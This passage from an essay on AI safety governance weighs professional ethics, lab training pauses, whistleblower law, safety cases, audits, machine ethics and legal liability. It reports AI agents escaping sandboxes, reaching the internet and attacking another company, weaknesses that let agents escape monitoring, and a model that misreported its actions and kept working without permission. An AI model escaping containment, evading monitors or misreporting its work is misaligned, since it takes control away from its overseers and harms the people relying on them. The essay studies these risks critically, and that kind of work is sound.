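Escapes from testing are like the first case, because each company that runs badly contained tests adds its own danger. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor excuse for running such a test. It is a better reason to stay in a race to build a system that could take control away from people, if the company that stays really is more careful, but every company in the race has a motive to believe that about itself.

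Another weakness of a pledge that depends on having a lead is that it lapses when the race is close, which is also when companies are under most pressure to cut corners. NSPE's code bars engineers from signing an unsafe plan even if another firm would sign it. Engineers can reasonably accept that rule because the law binds the other firm's engineers too, but an AI company that stops has no assurance that its competitors must also stop.

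Employees can also act together, as some did in July 2026 when they signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter is safer for each signer than a lone protest because a company cannot easily replace a large group of skilled staff. But signing does not commit anyone to refuse work, and employers can ignore the letter.

### Who decides when a pause ends?

AI companies have nonetheless stopped work several times. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. That month Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another of its agents escaped in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

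The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

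Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's progress. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

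Anthropic then announced a longer delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the training of its latest model, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) gives the details:

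- Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety.
- It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.
- During the delay, its staff have fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Some of this is what a conscientious engineer would do. OpenAI stopped, looked for faults and repaired them before restarting. Amodei says no safety incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which the company accepted in the same month as its initial public offering. Anthropic had dropped its pledge nine months earlier, so the delay was more cautious than that change of policy would suggest.

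But in each case the company that wanted to resume work also decided when it was safe. If an inspector closes a bridge, the owner can't reopen it just because the owner's staff are satisfied. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive recommends, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A different chief executive could shorten Anthropic's wait or drop it.

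The pauses are therefore better evidence of managers' caution than of a professional duty. Employees' consciences may have influenced the decisions, but outsiders cannot tell how much. A case in which an engineer stopped a training run against her managers' wishes and kept her job would be clearer evidence of such a duty, but there seems to be no public example at a leading AI company.

### What protects an employee who speaks out?

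Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has prohibited companies that train the largest models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) from punishing certain employees who report danger.

The employee may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody in the company with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute applies that term only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

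These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed agents leaving notes in a software store might not qualify, and even a safety researcher might struggle to show that the notes pointed to a catastrophe. She would have a stronger case if the company had broken its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. But a company can eliminate that ground for reporting by removing the relevant promise from its framework, although it must publish and explain the change.

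An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but dangerous AI work may not break any law. In the European Union, whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

Even good whistleblower protection would fall short of a professional duty. SB 53 allows an employee to report a danger, whereas NSPE's code requires it. An employee who fears losing friends or a valuable shareholding can stay silent without breaking SB 53.

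### Do professions mature after disasters?

Defenders of the professional model can reply that other professions once looked just as weak. Choi points out that medicine and law had little prestige and were weakened by infighting when courts began to develop malpractice law. Many safeguards came only after people died. Texas began to license engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children. Medicine adopted the Nuremberg Code on human experiments in 1947, after the crimes of Nazi doctors. On this view, AI development is a young occupation that has only just had its first serious accidents.

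This is a good answer to the objection that today's lack of licences and sanctions proves the model wrong. It is weaker as a prediction, because disasters do not reliably turn a field into a profession. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25 radiation machine contributed to massive overdoses that killed several patients, yet most programmers still need no licence. A new code also does not necessarily end the abuse it condemns. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, until a public scandal ended it. Congress then passed a law on research in 1974.

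To learn from disasters, people must also survive them and have time to change their practices. Engineers and legislators had decades to make boilers safer. AI companies release new models every few months, and some of the accidents that critics fear would leave no one alive to write a better safety code.

Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk AI without waiting for a disaster, starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. Licensing would solve the problem of the ten engineers if the law also required a licensed person to approve any dangerous test or release in advance. But that person could honestly certify only what accepted methods can show. She might be able to confirm that a sandbox had no internet connection and that an alarm would stop the test. She would have to refuse to certify that a highly capable AI agent was safe for open-ended work.

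## What do critics propose to add?

No accepted method exists for showing that an AI agent is safe for open-ended work. Some critics want to develop one while still treating AI as an artefact. Others want to change what the system aims at, teach it ethics, or have the law treat it as an agent or even a person, and the remaining option is not to build it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to show that their platforms were safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. *Clear, Compelling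 Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case relative to a given context, so a case for an agent that reads contracts does not cover one that can cancel them.

Suppose the tubing firm whose AI agent cut off a hospital wants to use the agent again. It claims that the agent can look for savings without depriving a patient of supplies, and supports this with three smaller claims:

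| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can propose a cancellation but cannot carry it out | Its account can't send notices, and testers failed to get round this in 200 attempts |
| A reviewer will reject dangerous proposals | Reviewers rejected 57 of the 60 dangerous proposals that testers had planted |
| The firm can reverse a mistake in time | Cancellations take effect after 14 days, and in a drill staff reversed one in two days |

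The argument connecting the claims is that a dangerous cancellation would have to get past the reviewer and then go unnoticed for two weeks, which the firm considers very unlikely.

This argument is persuasive but may not be sound, because the patient could still miss her treatment even if all the evidence in the table is true. The testers' planted proposals all named the customer, but in the careful version of the hospital example, the agent's summary didn't mention that the tubing went to a hospital, so the reviewer would have seen nothing to reject. The delay helps only if somebody at the hospital hears about the notice.

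A real safety case has failed in a similar way. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Leveson has also warned that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

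OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, eight days after another of its agents escaped. The company wants to require "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It does not yet demand full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", because AI models gain complex new abilities at each level and are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

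Bu, in *OpenAI Publishes Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team argues that its methods for alignment, containment and monitoring are good enough.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
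3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

The automatic pause was apparently missing during the September escape. The dissenting report gives someone a reason to ask what the tubing firm's testers forgot, but a dissenter can miss things too. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on the failures. A safety case written a month earlier could have reported good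 results on every test then available.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be a great improvement if fully carried out, but he doubts it would be enough.

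### Outside scrutiny

Everyone with a veto over OpenAI's training runs works for OpenAI. Outside scrutiny is meant to correct this. It fits the artefact view, since inspectors already examine lifts, aircraft and power stations. OpenAI has asked for some of this scrutiny. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits the company to working for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress passes them, to supporting state laws. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

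Two Californian bills and a White House agreement show how much the details matter. This section describes the bills as they stood in 2025, when neither became law. Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the agreement on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press describes it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

| | Who checks | Against what | Sanction |
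|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that the attorney general approves | Each body's own approved safety plan | Loss of certification, and with it a defence against some injury claims |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who register with the state | Whatever the law or contract behind the audit requires | None for the developer, but people can report a bad auditor |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | The company's internal controls | None in law |

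Of the three proposals, only SB 813 gives developers a legal benefit for being certified. This is also its main weakness, because a lenient certifier would leave the public less safe and make it harder for victims to sue. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require any AI company to hire one. The accord gives each company an auditor with no legal power, so a company that ignored a bad report would risk only its reputation.

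An auditor's independence depends a good deal on who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. A state could pay AI auditors from a similar fund, financed by a levy on developers.

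That would make auditors more honest but not more knowledgeable. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a meter, but no instrument can measure what an AI agent is trying to do. AI auditors could at least check sandboxes and alarms, as a licensed engineer could, and measure how long staff take to respond. OpenAI failed on points like these in July, so such audits would be worth having even if nobody learned to determine a model's goals.

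### Engineering what the system aims at

Safety cases and audits help people judge a system's safeguards, but they don't stop a very capable system from getting around those safeguards. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Yampolskiy and Fox propose addressing this by making the system's goals the main thing engineers design.

These critics agree with Bryson about what machines are. They write that intelligent machines should be tools, without a desire for freedom or a capacity for pain, and that people should not give them rights. They are also critical of attempts to make machines moral by choosing a school of ethics for them. A machine could pass a test of moral knowledge by predicting what people would say is right, without being motivated to do it.

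But the critics reject the usual way of making a dangerous tool safe, arguing that rules and barriers are no use against a system cleverer than the people who set them. They accept confinement as a stopgap for weaker systems, and suggest asking a confined AI only "safe questions". In their example, a scientist has worked out two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. The answer can be as short as a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Neither cure can be a trick by the AI, because the scientist worked out both himself, so he loses three years if the AI misleads him.

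The hardest problem, in their view, is a system that designs its own successors. Its goals would have to remain safe through thousands of generations. Suppose each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping the right goals. The chance that the goals survive 1,000 versions is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each version of an AI system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that 1,000 successive versions all avoid failure is about 99.9%. Testing cannot easily demonstrate a failure rate that low, so Yampolskiy and Fox would like each version to prove mathematically that its next upgrade is safe.

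They acknowledge that a single bug could invalidate the proof, as could a hardware fault that later changed the system. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI may therefore be unable to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. It helps the engineers that a system with the right goals would try to keep them, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want people to die.

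The main objection, which arises before any of this mathematics, is that nobody knows how to write down the goal Yampolskiy and Fox want. They want it to cover all human values at once, because a system that pursued only one, such as happiness, might do terrible things for its sake. Today's models also get their goals from training, so developers don't write those goals in code that a proof could examine. Corrigibility and neutrality about shutdown are more modest targets, and researchers can at least begin to measure them.

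Yampolskiy and Fox are also too pessimistic about barriers for present systems. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. These measures may not contain a superhuman system, but nobody has to rely on them for that yet. Yampolskiy and Fox are still right that engineers can't make up for bad goals by adding restrictions as a system becomes more capable.

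### Should machines reason about ethics?

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral behaviour into machines. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) distinguish implicitly ethical machines, which are designed to avoid bad consequences, from explicitly ethical machines, which are designed to behave ethically. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give the example of a cash machine, which is implicitly ethical because it pays out the right sum but has no concept of honesty. A robot that weighed a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine would be explicitly ethical.

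Machine ethicists call such a robot an "artificial moral agent". It need not be conscious, and Formosa and Ryan leave open whether anybody could hold it responsible, so it may not be a moral agent in the full sense. It is meant to cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think that ordinary safety engineering can keep machines from harming people. Lift doors have sensors and lawn mowers have guards, and nobody suggests teaching ethics to either machine. If a machine is unpredictable, people can restrict where it operates. AlphaGo, for example, only plays the board game Go.

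Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable patients, but its trainer makes it safe without expecting it to reason about right and wrong. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of heart attack, advises the operator, who still makes the decision. They therefore want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

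Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster needs only to be safe. They argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of case, if there is no time to ask a person or some other reason not to:

- **Doing nothing allows harm.** A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
- **Two people's safety conflicts.** A self-driving car may have to hit one person or another, and a robot nurse may have too little medicine for everyone.
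- **Safety conflicts with another value.** The safest robot might always make patients take their medicine, even when they refuse.

Restricting the machine also has a drawback. Robbins later suggested enclosing AI, as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes. For self-driving cars, this would mean zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that if the cars are safer than human drivers, confining them to special zones would leave everyone outside those zones exposed to the more dangerous human drivers.

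Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, answer that a car has to make such decisions only because people chose to put it on the road. They are right that this is a choice, but if self-driving cars would save many lives, keeping them off the road is also a moral choice and needs a justification.

Formosa and Ryan have the better argument about cars, but it applies less often to AI agents in offices. The tubing firm's agent did not have to cancel the contract within a second, so it could have asked first. The difficulty was the number of decisions, because a manager with 400 proposals a day needs the agent to know which ones a decent person would worry about. Some moral understanding would help the agent do this, even if it never made the final choice.

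A moratorium has also become hard to define, because language models learn to discuss ethics from their training text, whether or not anyone intends it. Anthropic also trains its Claude models with a written statement of values called a constitution. Moral training is at best another barrier that sometimes fails. It may be why the newest model in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests stopped and the oldest carried on, but the models also differed in other ways.

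Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a truly autonomous machine is necessarily ethical. On his account, a machine acts autonomously only if people can explain its behaviour by coherent reasons it could give. Suppose a machine lies because lying is convenient. If everyone lied for that reason, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being convenient. The machine's reasoning is therefore self-contradictory, so its lie does not count as an action.

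Hooker's theory gives an engineer no protection. If a machine attacks a hospital's computers, he can say that it was not truly autonomous, but that does not undo the damage. His theory would also remove a safeguard, because he holds that people must respect an autonomous machine's choices. An owner going on holiday, for example, may not lock a well-behaved household robot in a cupboard against its will. He allows people to restrain such a machine only as much as is needed to prevent unethical behaviour, so an operator who wanted to stop it on mere suspicion would have to justify doing so.

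### Treating the system as an agent in law

"Agent" has another meaning in agency law, where it refers to someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. The principal is often legally responsible for what the agent does. Estate agents and employees can both be agents. Some legal scholars want to apply parts of this law to AI without treating the system as a person.

Their first concern is that many laws depend on what somebody knew or intended. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot has no intentions, a company could escape liability by having one make the statement.

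*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI systems by objective standards. A court could presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether its conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would have to meet these standards and reduce the risks it creates. They remain responsible throughout, so the proposal stays close to the artefact view.

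If courts also held a firm liable for its AI agent as they do for its employees, much as Burton and colleagues suggest, the tubing firm would have to pay even if every human there had been careful. But an employer is often not liable when an employee goes off on what English judges have called "a frolic of his own". If courts borrowed this rule as well, OpenAI could argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was such a frolic, because nobody had asked for it. The law would then not cover the harm that people most fear from AI agents. A statute on AI agents would have to exclude that defence and specify who the principal is when one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it, and a third uses it.

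*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the artefact view by proposing legal duties for the AI agent itself. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. A corrupt official's AI assistant, for instance, would refuse to help him spy illegally on his opponents. Language models can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, whereas earlier scholars had imagined translating a few rules into code.

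The proposal for law-following agents addresses a danger that liability handles badly, because the official may control the people who would otherwise sue or prosecute him. It would also have forbidden the attack on Hugging Face, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime. But a law-following agent can still do any harm that the law permits, including cancelling the contract in the dialysis patient's case.

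A person may obey the law for fear of prison, but an AI agent with a legal duty will obey only if its training has made it do so. Developers therefore still face the problem of checking what they have trained, though the law gives them a clearer standard than "human values" to train and test for.

### Legal personhood

The most radical legal proposal would make some AI systems legal persons. This status need not imply that they are conscious or can be morally wronged. A company, which feels nothing, is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for the damage they caused.

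The case for making the agent itself liable is strongest where no human was careless. The dialysis patient could sue the agent without having to work out whether the developer, the firm or the manager had made a mistake. The agent would pay from a fund or insurance policy in its own name. If several companies had contributed to the harm, they could divide the cost after she was paid.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, reply that an electronic person would mainly protect the humans behind it. Suppose the firm gives its agent a fund of £1 million, and a court awards the patient £5 million. If the firm is liable, she can claim the full amount. If only the agent is liable, she receives £1 million, and the firm can set up a new agent the next day. The agent would not suffer from the judgment, and it would behave no better unless somebody retrained it.

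Similarly, the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled against the creditors, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own.

Supporters of personhood could answer that the law should require a large enough fund, or let victims sue the owners when the money runs out. Either rule would help the patient, but the law can also require the firm to buy insurance, or make it strictly liable, without making the agent a person. Formosa and Ryan, who are more sympathetic to moral machines than Bryson is, likewise suggest that regulators could fill responsibility gaps by making manufacturers or owners liable, and they mention compulsory insurance for self-driving cars. Personhood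 therefore adds little for victims and creates a liability shield that legislators then have to remove. If an AI system were a moral patient, it might need rights for its own protection, but this would not justify making it responsible for debts.

### Not building it

All these proposals assume that somebody will build the system. The first of Hansson's four practices is to remove the hazard, which for the most dangerous AI systems may mean not building them. Not building a system removes the risk that it will escape from a sandbox, and the need to determine its goals and whether it can suffer.

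Yampolskiy and Fox think it is unethical to research general AI without careful safety design in advance, and they propose review boards like those that oversee medical experiments. A board would decide whether a project concerned narrow AI, such as a mail-sorting system, or might lead to a general system. It could then supervise projects of the second kind, limit their funding, or ban them partially or completely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe.

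Yampolskiy and Fox cite as a precedent the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different species and ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning dangerous pathogens. Scientists have largely kept to the rules since then, which shows that researchers can hold back from dangerous work even when it might give their laboratory an advantage over others. But the biologists gave up only a small part of their research, while a ban on general AI would stop the main business of some very rich companies. Review boards would also struggle to classify today's language models, because developers can use the same model to sort mail or, with a few tools, to run an AI agent.

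A ban would mean giving up real benefits if advanced AI could cure diseases or prevent accidents, and a country that observed it would want proof that others did too. The biggest training runs need vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which would give inspectors something large to look for. But as methods improve, a given ability tends to require less computing, so a ban based on the size of training runs would become harder to enforce.

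Engineers who remove a hazard usually look for a safer way to do the same job. That is often possible with AI agents. The tubing firm wanted to save money and didn't need software that could end a contract to do so. A program with no access to email could have listed the least profitable contracts, and an employee could have telephoned the customers before deciding which contracts to cancel.
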